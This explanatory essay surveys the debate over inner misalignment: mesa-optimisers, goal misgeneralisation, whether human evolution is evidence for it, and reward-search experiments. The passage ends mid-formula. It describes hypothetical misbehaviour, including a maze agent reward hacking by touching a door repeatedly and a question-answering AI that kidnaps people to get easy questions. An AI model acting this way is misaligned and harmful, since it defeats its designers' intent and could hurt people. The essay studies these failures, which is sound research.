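# Inner misalignment in AI training: does it arise under many conditions, or only under conditions like evolution's?

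## What inner misalignment is and what the dispute is about

Inner misalignment occurs when a trained AI system pursues something other than the criterion that training selected for. It usually stays hidden during training and becomes apparent once conditions change. AI safety researchers worry about it because a capable system pursuing the wrong thing could do great harm, and because good training scores do not rule it out.

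The best-known example of inner misalignment comes from evolution. Natural selection shaped humans by reproductive success, yet humans use contraception. Some writers see this as one instance of a general tendency of training. Others think it arose from conditions specific to evolution that are mostly absent from AI training. The answer affects how much misalignment to expect from the methods AI companies use.

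### How training works

A modern AI system is a neural network, which one can picture as a very large formula. The formula contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, often many billions of them, and their values settle what comes out for any given input. The network with its parameters filled in is a model. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Developers write down a loss, a function that measures how bad the model's outputs are on a set of training examples, and a procedure called gradient descent lowers it step by step. If θ stands for all the parameters together and L(θ) for the average loss on the training examples, each step makes the change

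θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ), the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, and a program or a human judge scores the results. This score is the reward, and training increases it instead of decreasing a loss. Researchers call such a model a policy or an agent.

Training adjusts the model's parameters using only scores from situations that come up during training. Once in use, the model encounters other kinds of situations, a change known as distribution shift. If training has stopped by then, the loss no longer changes the parameters, which still determine how the model behaves.

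### A strict sense and a looser one

The strict definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap in that they don't do any searching themselves.

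A network could, however, come to run its own planning procedure. There would then be two optimisers, the training procedure and the network it produced. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". "Learned optimiser" means the same thing. The network's objective is one that training found and that led to good scores, not one the programmers wrote. Inner misalignment in the strict sense is a difference between this learned objective and the training objective.

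The definition is precise but hard to apply, because it depends on what happens inside the network. To show that a model is misaligned in this sense, researchers have to show that it searches and what it searches for. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that existing systems contained no dangerous learned optimisers and that the conditions that produce them were very poorly understood.

The looser sense does not require search. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* counts a policy as inner misaligned if it acts competently but undesirably in a new setting and its behaviour there would receive little reward from the original reward function. This is also called goal misgeneralisation, because the policy's abilities carry over to the new setting but its goal does not. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Inner Alignment* also lists goal misgeneralisation as a failure of inner alignment, although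 its wording still assumes a learned optimiser. The essay offers a second definition based on the policy's internals, in which a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that tracks the policy's own estimates of how good those outcomes are. Under this definition, a policy with no such representations is neither aligned nor misaligned.

The looser sense is better for comparing evolution with AI training, because we can apply it before we know whether a model searches. "Inner misalignment", when used here without a qualifier, has that sense.

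### How it differs from a badly chosen reward

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes, earning 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red. Rewarding the agent for reaching something red would have given the same scores in every training maze, so the scores alone don't favour either rule. Which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. If it goes to the red object, the reward was fine, but the agent learned a proxy that matched the reward in training and doesn't match it in the new maze.

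In a different version of the maze story, the designers want the agent to get out of the maze, but they write a reward that gives it one point each time it touches a door. The agent stops at the first door and touches it over and over. It has learned to do what the reward encourages, so the fault lies with the designers. Researchers call this kind of failure outer misalignment or reward misspecification, and they call the agent's behaviour reward hacking.

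*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes a test for telling the two apart. The test moves the trained policy to a new environment without retraining it. If the policy acts incompetently, its abilities have failed to carry over, and the question of goals does not arise. If it acts competently and does what people wanted, it is aligned. If it acts competently but does something they did not want, a high score for that behaviour from the original reward function points to outer misalignment, and a low score points to inner misalignment.

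The test works well for mazes but less well when the setting changes a lot, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to the new setting. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* describes an AI that is rewarded for correct answers and ends up kidnapping people to make them ask it easy questions. The reward is to blame by this test, since the AI scores very well by kidnapping. But rewarding correct answers seemed proper for a question-answering system, and it seems odd to fault the reward for not accounting for kidnapping.

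For such cases, *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests looking at the cause of the misbehaviour and asking how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent it. If correcting a few examples would have been easy and sufficient, the rewards were at fault. If a strong inductive bias would have kept the misbehaviour going despite a great many corrections, the case counts as inner misalignment. The difference is therefore one of degree. The Alignment Forum's entry acknowledges that even experienced researchers often cannot tell the two apart, and that both can occur together.

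### The human case and two readings of it

Evolution roughly selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism's genes in later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Human brains plan and search, but seldom to increase that fitness. People generally do not care how common their genes are; they use birth control, and some choose to have no children. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that are often conflated. The modest claim, which hardly anyone should dispute, is that humans regularly trade genetic fitness off against other values. The bolder claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Hubinger and colleagues call the human case an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to stand up to intense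 scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky puts much more weight on it. He is the best-known advocate of the broad view, which holds that many training setups, including ordinary ones, should be expected to produce serious inner misalignment. He states this view in item 16 of *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. He writes that training hard on an exact loss function does not by itself create a representation of that function inside the AI that the AI keeps pursuing in changed environments. His evidence is that selection on a very simple and exact criterion did not give humans an inner drive towards that criterion, and that this is "the only case we know about". He also argues on theoretical grounds that a search with limited resources finds solutions in some order, and that the first ones to do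 well on the outer criterion do not pursue it inwardly.

In item 21 of the same list, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a model's wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, which raise the loss. But a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case and departs from it elsewhere causes no error during training, so nothing corrects it. He expects this of both natural selection and gradient descent, and concludes that abilities will carry over to new conditions further than alignment will. He treats bad rewards as a separate danger. Human raters make systematic errors, and a system that learned faithfully from their ratings would learn those errors too.

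Item 16 makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that training a system on a criterion does not guarantee that the system will pursue it, and the red doors example is enough to show that it might not. The strong claim is that training should be expected to find misaligned solutions first. The two camps disagree about this claim, which needs support from the theory or from the human case.

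Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since restated the broad view in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology. They also grant, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that gradient descent differs from natural selection in important ways. The difference they identify offers little reassurance, because love and friendship arose in humans through features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks.

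The narrow view is that divergence as extreme as evolution's depends on special features of evolution, so the human case gives no reason to expect it from AI training. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the fullest case for this view. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden gain in general ability during which earlier alignment methods stop working, and people who predict it often cite the rise of humanity as a precedent. Pope replies that "human evolution is not an allegory or a warning". He describes it as a series of events caused by particular mechanisms, and argues that we can't draw lessons from it about AI development if AI development lacks those mechanisms.

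Pope attributes misalignment in evolution's case to its two-level structure, in which genes build a learner that then acquires its own values. A human brain keeps training throughout life, on reward signals and on errors in its own predictions, so a person alive today is a new learner who grew up among contraceptives and supermarkets. The usual account instead treats humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. In Pope's account, the two environments produced separate training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that the results differ. He had argued in an earlier post, from 2022, that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is weak evidence of how far an AI's values will stray, and that learning within a human lifetime is a better guide, though he has since added that being a better guide than evolution is a very low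 bar.

Pope rejects the inference from the human case, but he does not claim that AI training is safe. He thinks that AI systems that keep refining their own training data could drift away from values compatible with human ones, although he judges the risk manageable.

The two sides also use "inner misalignment" in different senses. Yudkowsky mostly uses the strict sense. He writes of "inner optimization" and pictures a trained system that has become a powerful optimiser in its own right. Pope uses the looser sense and argues about whether values and behaviour shift between training and deployment. "Optimiser" can also refer to two different things in the brain. When Pope writes "inner optimizer", he means the brain as a learning process, with reward circuitry and prediction error as its loss. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, the brain is an optimiser because it plans, and its objective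 is whatever the person is pursuing.

The argument continues, but it has changed. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to a breeder choosing which animals to mate, rather than to natural selection. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence from AI systems is now much better evidence than the analogy ever was.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

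Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of what would repeat evolution's outcome by evolution's own mechanism with the question of what would cause inner misalignment by any mechanism.

An exchange from 2023 shows how this happens. Pope had set out what an AI developer would have to do to cause a sharp left turn "due to the same mechanistic reasons" as the human one, beginning with deliberately creating an inner optimiser. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz called these requirements far too narrow. He asked why it should matter whether anyone created the inner optimiser deliberately, since either it exists or it does not. Pope had listed only what it would take to repeat the human case, though Mowshowitz's objection would be strong against a list of everything that can lead to misalignment. Pope replied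 beneath the post that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood his own.

The mistake can be made in both directions. Even if AI training lacks evolution's two levels, it could still produce misaligned systems. The maze agent, for example, needs no second level to end up chasing red objects. Conversely, an experiment in which ordinary training produced a misaligned model would not show that the human case was good evidence, because the model might have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to how humans came to use contraception.

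Anyone who wants to judge a particular training setup can keep the two apart by taking the questions in this order:

1. What are its levels? Find each process that adjusts something, and note what it adjusts and by what criterion.
2. How closely do those levels match evolution's? A close match makes the human case directly relevant. A poor match removes that one reason for concern and leaves the others standing.
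3. Could a second level form without anyone planning it? A setup with one level on paper may still produce a model that learns or searches on its own account.
4. Is one level enough? Even if no second level forms, training may favour a proxy, as it can with the red doors.
5. How good is the evidence for each answer? Experiments on trained models, theoretical arguments and the human case each bear on some of these questions and not on others, so an experiment that settles the fourth may leave the second exactly where it was.

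## Describing a training process by its levels, with evolution as the example

A training process has as many levels as it has separate procedures that adjust something. Ordinary AI training has one level, because the only such procedure is gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters. Evolution has two, one nested inside the other. Natural selection changes genomes over generations, and each genome builds a brain that then changes itself by learning. This arrangement is called bi-level optimisation.

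The slower procedure is the outer loop, and it chooses settings, which we can call g. The faster one is the inner loop, a learner that runs under those settings. The settings give the learner an inner reward, F_g, which is the signal it trains on. Let E be the environment it grows up in, and let w(g, E) be what a fresh learner turns into after training on F_g in E. The outer loop then searches for

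g* = argmax_g C(w(g, E))

Here C is the outer criterion, and "argmax_g" means the choice of g that maximizes the expression after it. C ranks learners by how they turn out, and that ranking is then used to change g, but C plays no part in the learner's own training.

In evolution, g is the genome and w is the adult brain. F is the brain's reward circuitry together with the brain's errors in predicting its own senses, and C is inclusive genetic fitness. The argmax is an idealisation, since selection only shifts the mix of genes a little in each generation and may never reach the best genome. Ordinary training has no g to search over. Gradient descent changes the parameters w directly, using the same score that ranks the models.

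| | Evolution | Ordinary AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes how learning works | The genome (g) | Training code that developers write |
| What learning changes | Connections in the brain (w) | The network's parameters (w) |
| What drives the learning | Reward circuitry and prediction error (F) | The loss or reward |
| What changes the settings | Natural selection, by genetic fitness (C) | Developers, by whatever they want from the model |

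As the bottom row shows, developers try out different settings, so even ordinary training has a kind of human outer loop. The outer loop could also be fully automatic. Quintin Pope described one that would start a population of models with random parameters, train them on the current F, score them on C, adjust F so that the next population will score higher, and repeat. Researchers have run similar experiments.

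The formula also simplifies biology. Genomes directly specify some circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably those that pull a hand off a hot stove, so a newborn brain isn't blank. Pope accepts this, but claims that people learn most of what they know and most of what they value during their own lives.

### What a genome can specify

If the genome affects adult values mainly by setting up a learning process, it is hard to see how it could write a particular learned concept into the brain, or attach a value to one. Part of the difficulty is size. A genome can list every connection when the brain is small enough. *A critique of pure learning* gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses are wired in largely the same way in every individual of an inbred strain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev,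 Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full table of those connections would take at most about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, but the wiring of the cortex would take at least 10¹⁵, around a million times more. So the human genome has to contain rules for growing connections rather than a list of them. A very simple rule would be "connect to your four nearest neighbours".

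A commenter on *The heritability of human values* similarly guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

However, short rules can encode a lot of ability. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used a much smaller "genomic" network to generate its connection strengths. They trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the result, used the small one's output as the large one's new starting point, and repeated this many times. The large network then got 94% of digits right before any further training with 322-fold compression, and 79% with 1,038-fold compression. Full training without compression gave about 98%, and guessing would give 10%. Real genomes presumably do something comparable, since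 spiders build webs soon after birth and rats fear the smell of foxes without having met one. The experiment is enough to rule out the quick argument that a small genome can only produce simple behaviour, though it isn't a realistic model of evolution because both networks were trained by gradient descent.

The more serious obstacle is that nobody can predict where a learned concept will be stored. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner compares the genome to an AI developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but before training starts, nobody can say which part of the network will hold it or in what form. The developer therefore can't write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. Turner thinks the genome is in the same position. It helps to build the brain that will eventually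 contain the concept of death, but it can't include a circuit that fires exactly when someone thinks about dying. The same goes for thoughts about family or about cheating on a partner.

Signals from the senses are different because they arrive at predictable places. Turner sees no difficulty in the genome wiring a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and having it trigger reward.

Turner points out that the brains of people blind from birth are organised quite differently, which counts against the reply that learned concepts also end up in predictable places, with edges in one region, shapes in the next, and people somewhere further along. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in people blind from birth, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. After one discussion, Turner put the chance that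 the genome can access several interesting mental events at about 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%.

Some comments on the post argue that evolution produced ways around the problem. One describes imprinting in chicks. An inborn circuit responds to large things moving nearby, which are nearly always the parents, and this response guides the learning of a much more detailed concept of them. The crude circuit only has to pick out the right thing during a short period early in life. If a human or a glider appears during that period instead, the chick may follow it.

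Another commenter argues that animals had chemical systems for regulating hunger, fear and readiness to fight long before they had a cortex. On this account, the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from these systems, so its concepts become tied to them as they form. Thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the old fear response, although no gene encodes the concept of a man or a weapon. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed this mechanism, but he asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

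Both sides accept that the genome can influence learned concepts only indirectly, through cues that usually accompany the right thing, but they disagree about how well the cues work. Either way, F rewards things that correlate with fitness rather than fitness itself.

### Why nobody inherited a desire for genetic fitness

In 2022 Pope added an argument specific to fitness. Selection can only act on differences between individuals. Pope relies on a theory of learning in which people come to value something when reward arrives while they are thinking about it. No ancestral human thought about inclusive genetic fitness, since nobody knew that genes existed. So people did not vary in how much they valued it, and selection had no differences to act on. In terms of the formula, C ranks the learners that genomes produce in E, and none of those learners cared about C itself.

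Hubinger and colleagues had argued that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from anything they saw or heard, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an inborn model of it. The senses detect food and pain much more directly, so a genome can specify them easily.

Fitness would also make a poor reward signal. Nobody can measure it within a lifetime, because it depends on descendants not yet born, and the actions that raise it may come decades before the results. When rewards are this rare and delayed, engineers often add rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. Pope describes the reward people get from sex in the same terms, as an intermediate reward that worked because, for most of history, sex led to children often enough.

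The no-variation argument is convincing, but it only explains why one abstract value is absent. Ancestral humans had concepts of children and relatives, and they presumably differed in how much they wanted large families. Selection could have strengthened that desire until contraception held little appeal. The argument doesn't explain why that didn't happen. Perhaps a stronger desire for children made little difference while sex was producing them anyway.

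### A worked example with food

A reward can serve its purpose for a very long time and then stop. For example, suppose the inner reward F is sweetness and the outer criterion C is nutrition.

| Food | Sweetness (F) | Nutrition (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves | 1 | 2 |
| Sweets (available later) | 9 | −1 |

The ancestral environment, E₁, contains only fruit and leaves. A young animal starts with an estimate of 0 for each food, and every taste moves the estimate halfway towards the sweetness it experiences. After three tastes of each, its estimate is 4.375 for fruit (after 2.5 and 3.75) and 0.875 for leaves. The animal settles on fruit and gets 5 units of nutrition. A genome that rewarded bitterness instead would produce leaf-eaters, which get 2 units, so selection favours the taste for sweetness.

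If a genome rewarded nutrition directly, its carriers would also eat fruit and get 5. Selection in E₁ therefore cannot favour this genome over the one that rewards sweetness, just as training in the mazes did not favour pursuing doors over pursuing red objects.

Then sweets appear, and the environment becomes E₂. A child with the same genome and the same F tastes each of the three foods three times. Its estimates are then 7.875 for sweets, 4.375 for fruit and 0.875 for leaves. The child chooses sweets, and nutrition falls to −1. The learning worked as before, but the sweetest food is no longer the most nutritious.

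If E₂ lasted, selection would eventually act against the sweet tooth, since even leaf-eaters would do better. But that would take generations, while the child needs only a few tastes to learn to seek out sweet food.

### New learners and old ones

The child in the example grew up with sweets. An adult who grew up in E₁, stopped learning, and then moved to E₂ still has an estimate of 0 for sweets, having never encountered any while learning, and so keeps eating fruit and getting 5. An adult who had learned the broader rule "eat whatever smells sweetest" might eat the sweets instead. In symbols, the adult is w(g, E₁) placed in E₂, while the child is w(g, E₂).

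This is the distinction Pope draws between deployment and retraining. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* puts modern humans in the child's position, not the adult's. Pope expects behavior to differ more between two learners trained on different data than between two settings for the same learner. If Pope is right, treating the human case as deployment makes trained systems look less predictable than they are.

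Pope applies the same reasoning to ice cream. When a person eats it, their reward circuitry responds and makes them more inclined to eat it again. This is how reward normally works, so the only lesson Pope takes from it is not to reward an AI for bad actions. One critic agreed that an agent doing what it was rewarded for isn't an inner alignment failure, but thought it was still a problem because developers often reward the wrong thing for the sake of simplicity.

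A better objection is that Pope's distinction depends on what counts as the trained system. He is right that each generation trains a new brain, but if the trained system is the genome, evolution does fit the picture of training followed by deployment. Selection favoured g because C(w(g, E₁)) was high, and the same g then gave a low C(w(g, E₂)). Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Pope's description leaves everything evolution did out of "the system". He also found the result less comforting than Pope did, since it makes a learner's values depend heavily on the details of its training data.

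Both descriptions fit the facts, and the formula can express either, but they support different comparisons with AI. If the genome is the trained system, evolution illustrates the risk of choosing a reward function in one environment and using it to train new learners in another. That risk is much less relevant to a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, because no new learner appears.

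One of Pope's critics divides the levels of AI differently, comparing a language model's long initial training to evolution and its handling of a single prompt to a lifetime. On this view, modern AI already has two levels. Pope replies that the brain's learning rule corresponds to gradient descent, not to what a finished model does with a prompt. Settling this requires evidence about what happens inside models, which the formula can't provide.

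Humans also have a second gap, between F and what they end up valuing, in addition to the one between C and F. Pope gives the example of a button that would flood a person's brain with reward but kill a beloved relative. Most people wouldn't press it, because they care about the relative and not about reward as such. So humans don't maximise their inner reward either. Inner misalignment in AI corresponds to this second gap, while ordinary AI training has nothing that corresponds to the gap between C and F.

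### How much faster the inner loop runs

The two levels explain why human values could diverge from fitness. Pope also uses them to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, and that explanation depends mainly on how much learning happens at each level.

He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the total is

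2 × 31,536,000 × 20 = 1,261,440,000

or about 1.26 billion updates per person. Selection meanwhile takes one step. In most animals, nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, and the next generation starts again. Humans pass some of it on through culture. If 1 part in 10,000 survives, then

1,261,440,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

updates' worth of learning carries over for each step of selection. Pope rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

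On this account, human abilities took off when the results of learning began to accumulate. Brains had been learning quickly all along, so the takeoff didn't require them to improve suddenly. Pope compares this to an AI project that trains an enormous number of models, deletes each one, and then finds a way to keep some of what they learned.

The calculation assumes that one brain update carries as much useful information as one generation of selection. Pope thinks an update probably carries more, which would make his figure an underestimate, but he gives no measurement. An update may instead carry less, because updates half a second apart must often repeat one another, while a generation of selection draws on the births and deaths of a whole population. If a generation carried 1,000 times as much information as an update, culture's advantage would shrink to a factor of about 126, and at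 126,000 times as much it would vanish. The share that survives through culture is also an assumption, chosen to look cautious. The arithmetic makes a large advantage plausible, but the figure of 100,000 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

Nor does the figure say anything about values. A faster inner loop finds the sweets sooner, but it chooses them because F rewards sweetness.

### Culture and other ways around the genome

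Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the history behind the calculation. Pope's account depends on a large advantage having gone unused until humans began passing on what they learned. Kulveit points out that animals have many ways of passing information to their young other than through genes. Parents teach, and the young imitate them. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and pass on useful microbes. Beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. These make up about 10% of the neurons in some regions of the cortex, and Kulveit takes them to be a high-capacity channel for imitation. If so many non-genetic channels evolved, it would be odd for such a large advantage to have gone unused.

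Kulveit suggests that something else changed and made it worthwhile to pass on more knowledge. One candidate is symbolic language, which would have made existing channels far more useful, much as a modem gets more out of an old telephone line. Another is that ideas and practices began to spread and compete in their own right, which started a second evolutionary search running on human brains. He also imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits gives an ancestor magical powers. Ancestors there could have had ample capacity to pass on information for a long time but gained little from it until someone found the string. He argues that nobody knows whether real history was more like this or more like Pope's account, so it is too early to rule out similar jumps in AI.

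Pope replied that the channels through which animals pass on knowledge were already close to full. Each generation got roughly the same head start over what its genes alone would have given it, so knowledge didn't build up. In humans the amount passed on kept growing, and only then could fast learning within lifetimes speed up progress from one generation to the next. He added that the unused learning was necessary but that other conditions had to be right too, and that he had never claimed otherwise.

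Kulveit still disagreed. He thinks animals passed on little information because passing on more wasn't worth it, not because the channels were full. He noted that people have taught sign language to apes, which suggests to him that some brains were able to use a better code before they had one. He also objected that making Pope's "unused resource" more general makes the idea harder to refute and less informative about AI.

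Pope's reply answers the claim that animals already had what humans had, because a fixed head start differs from a growing stock of knowledge. But it doesn't show what made the stock start growing, which matters if we want to use the human case to judge how suddenly AI abilities could rise. Kulveit's caution on that point seems right.

The dispute matters less for values, because genomes still build learners on either account. But culture changes the environment those learners grow up in. What one generation learns becomes part of the next generation's E, so E can change much faster than selection can adjust g. In the food example, the problem starts only when people invent sweets. Kulveit remarks that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. Since other animals also have genomes and learning brains, two levels alone don't seem to produce a divergence as large as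 the human one.

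## Experiments in which an outer loop selects the reward

Nobody can rerun human evolution, but researchers can build processes with the same two levels on a computer and see which rewards they produce. In the process Pope described, the outer loop repeatedly adjusts the inner reward F so that fresh models trained on it will score higher on the outer criterion C. He suggests checking whether F rewards the models for doing well on C itself or only for things that tend to accompany a good score on C in that environment. In the latter case, he expects that high reward under F will no longer go with a high score on C once a new batch of models trains on the same F in a different environment.

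Researchers had built systems like this decades before Pope wrote, mostly to learn where animals' drives come from or how to make artificial agents learn faster. They were not trying to settle a dispute about misalignment.

### Evolving a sense of what is good

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Their simulated creatures inherited two small neural networks. An evaluation network rated the creature's situation, and an action network, which controlled its behavior, learned from those ratings during the creature's life. C had no written formula because creatures were selected by whether they survived. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

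That result depends partly on the kind of policy that controls the creatures. *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* rebuilt the 1992 testbed and compared neural networks with short lists of if-then rules over 4,000 trials. The agents that used rules survived about 202 steps longer on average.

Batali and Grundy (1996) argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an inborn way to tell which actions help it reproduce. Pain is an example, since much of what damages an animal also hurts. They argued that such a "motivation system" has to evolve together with the behaviours it evaluates, and simulated populations in which it did.

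Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, such as food, which an animal responds to from birth, from secondary rewards, such as the sound of a tin opening, which it learns to value because they predict primary ones. Ackley and Littman directly evolved an evaluation network that is closer to a secondary reward, so it isn't quite Pope's F. In later experiments, the outer loop searched for the primary reward and left the rest to learning.

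### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave an exact definition of the best reward for a given learner. In the notation used here, it is

F* = argmax_F 𝔼[C(h)]

Here h is the complete history of one lifetime, in which a fresh learner trains on F in an environment drawn at random from some set. 𝔼 is the average over many such lifetimes. C therefore scores everything the learner does, including its early mistakes, which gives an advantage to rewards that lead to fast learning.

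The outer loop was simpler than evolution. It tried every reward on a list of thousands of candidates, with no mutation or inheritance. The inner learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation and corrects one entry after each step.

In their Hungry-Thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. C goes up by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and water adds nothing. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and a drink keeps thirst away for only about ten steps. Of the 3,240 rewards they tried, this one led to the most eating:

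| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, being thirsty as well lowers its reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst is not part of C. Some rewards ignored thirst, and every reward that outperformed the best of these penalized it. Some rewards with other penalties kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but those agents spent so much time on water that they ate less. The search found both a proxy, avoiding thirst, and roughly the right size of penalty.

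*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) describes a second world in which the agent has to open boxes to find food. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step right after opening the box. C is the number of meals the agent eats. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so C stays at zero for the first half of its life.

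The best of 54,000 rewards for this version gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry beside a box that was just opening, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Opening an empty box was slightly better than doing nothing, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes and learning the way between them. It could then eat as soon as food appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point. When food was available throughout life, the search selected a different reward, which gave 0.1 or 0.2 for an opening box. C was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the environment.

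The largest gap between F and C appears in their foraging experiment. A bird moves around a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm without standing on it. It plans its route with a model of the world that it learns as it goes, but the model assumes that what the bird perceives now is all that matters. C counts worms eaten in 10,000 steps. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of a point for eating and a novelty score,

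novelty = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it has just repeated scores 0, and one it last took ten steps ago scores 0.9.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

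Rewarding the bird for exactly what C counts gave the worst result of the three. The bird's model continued to predict food where the bird had found it before, and the bird got stuck. The novelty reward kept the bird moving through all the corridors.

### Learning the reward by gradient descent

Trying every reward function works only when the functions are tiny. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) made F a neural network and trained it by gradient descent. Their method calculates how a small change to F would change the learner's policy, and how that would affect the learner's total score over its lifetime. They made 200,000 updates to F, each averaged over 64 parallel lifetimes. Each lifetime began with a randomly initialised policy and lasted between 50 and 5,000 attempts at a task, depending on the experiment.

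In one task, a learner has to pick up a key before it can open any of three boxes. C gives no reward for the key, and the value of each box's contents varies between lifetimes. Learners trained directly on C never learned to open a box. Learners trained on the learned F explored almost as well as a hand-designed strategy, because F had come to reflect that the key is always necessary. In another task, two objects swap values every 250 attempts, and F started to penalise the learner's current favourite shortly before each swap. This made the learner less committed to its choice and quicker to change it.

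Both the inner and outer loops here use gradient descent, and during the search the outer loop makes changes far more often than evolution does. Zheng and colleagues adjusted F after every five updates to the policy, partway through the learner's life, whereas natural selection takes one step per generation. To test the finished F, they held it fixed and trained new learners on it, so the results above show what a fixed F does over a lifetime in the kind of task it was developed on.

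Researchers have also used outer loops to control other parts of learning. Zheng and colleagues cite systems that learned how heavily to discount future rewards, which extra tasks to practise, or the inner learner's entire objective. Pope's question also applies to the last group.

### Why the best reward differs from the criterion

One reason is delay. The Q-learning agents discount future reward by 1% per step, so a meal 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a meal now (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004. C applies no discount, so a meal at the end of life counts as much as one at the start. A reward for opening boxes or drinking water gives the learner part of that later benefit soon enough to affect what it does next. Feedback can also be missing altogether, as in the boxes experiment, where the agent has no meals to learn from in the first half of its life.

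The review *Learning and evolution* describes the same difficulty in animals. An animal's senses supply an enormous amount of information throughout its life, but this information indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing or how it should change. Evolution may be able to turn some of this information into a reward signal that the animal generates itself.

The length of the agent's life also affects which reward works best. Singh and colleagues accept that a plain reward for fitness would eventually lead to the best behaviour if the agent had enough time in an unchanging world, a learning method sure to converge, and an adequate view of its situation. But the meals it misses while learning lower its score on C. Even small features of the learner can affect which reward makes it learn fastest. Their Q-learners start with estimates close to zero. If F gives −0.01 for every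 hungry step, any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores. If F gives 0 for hunger, the agent loses this incentive to explore, and rewards of that kind did much worse.

More time would not have helped the foraging bird, because its model can't represent where the next worm might be. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of rewards for play and exploration is to compensate for such limitations. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by trying only to maximise its descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values things like food and sex.

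Pope calls evolution's solution reward shaping. In the strict technical sense, a shaping reward has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

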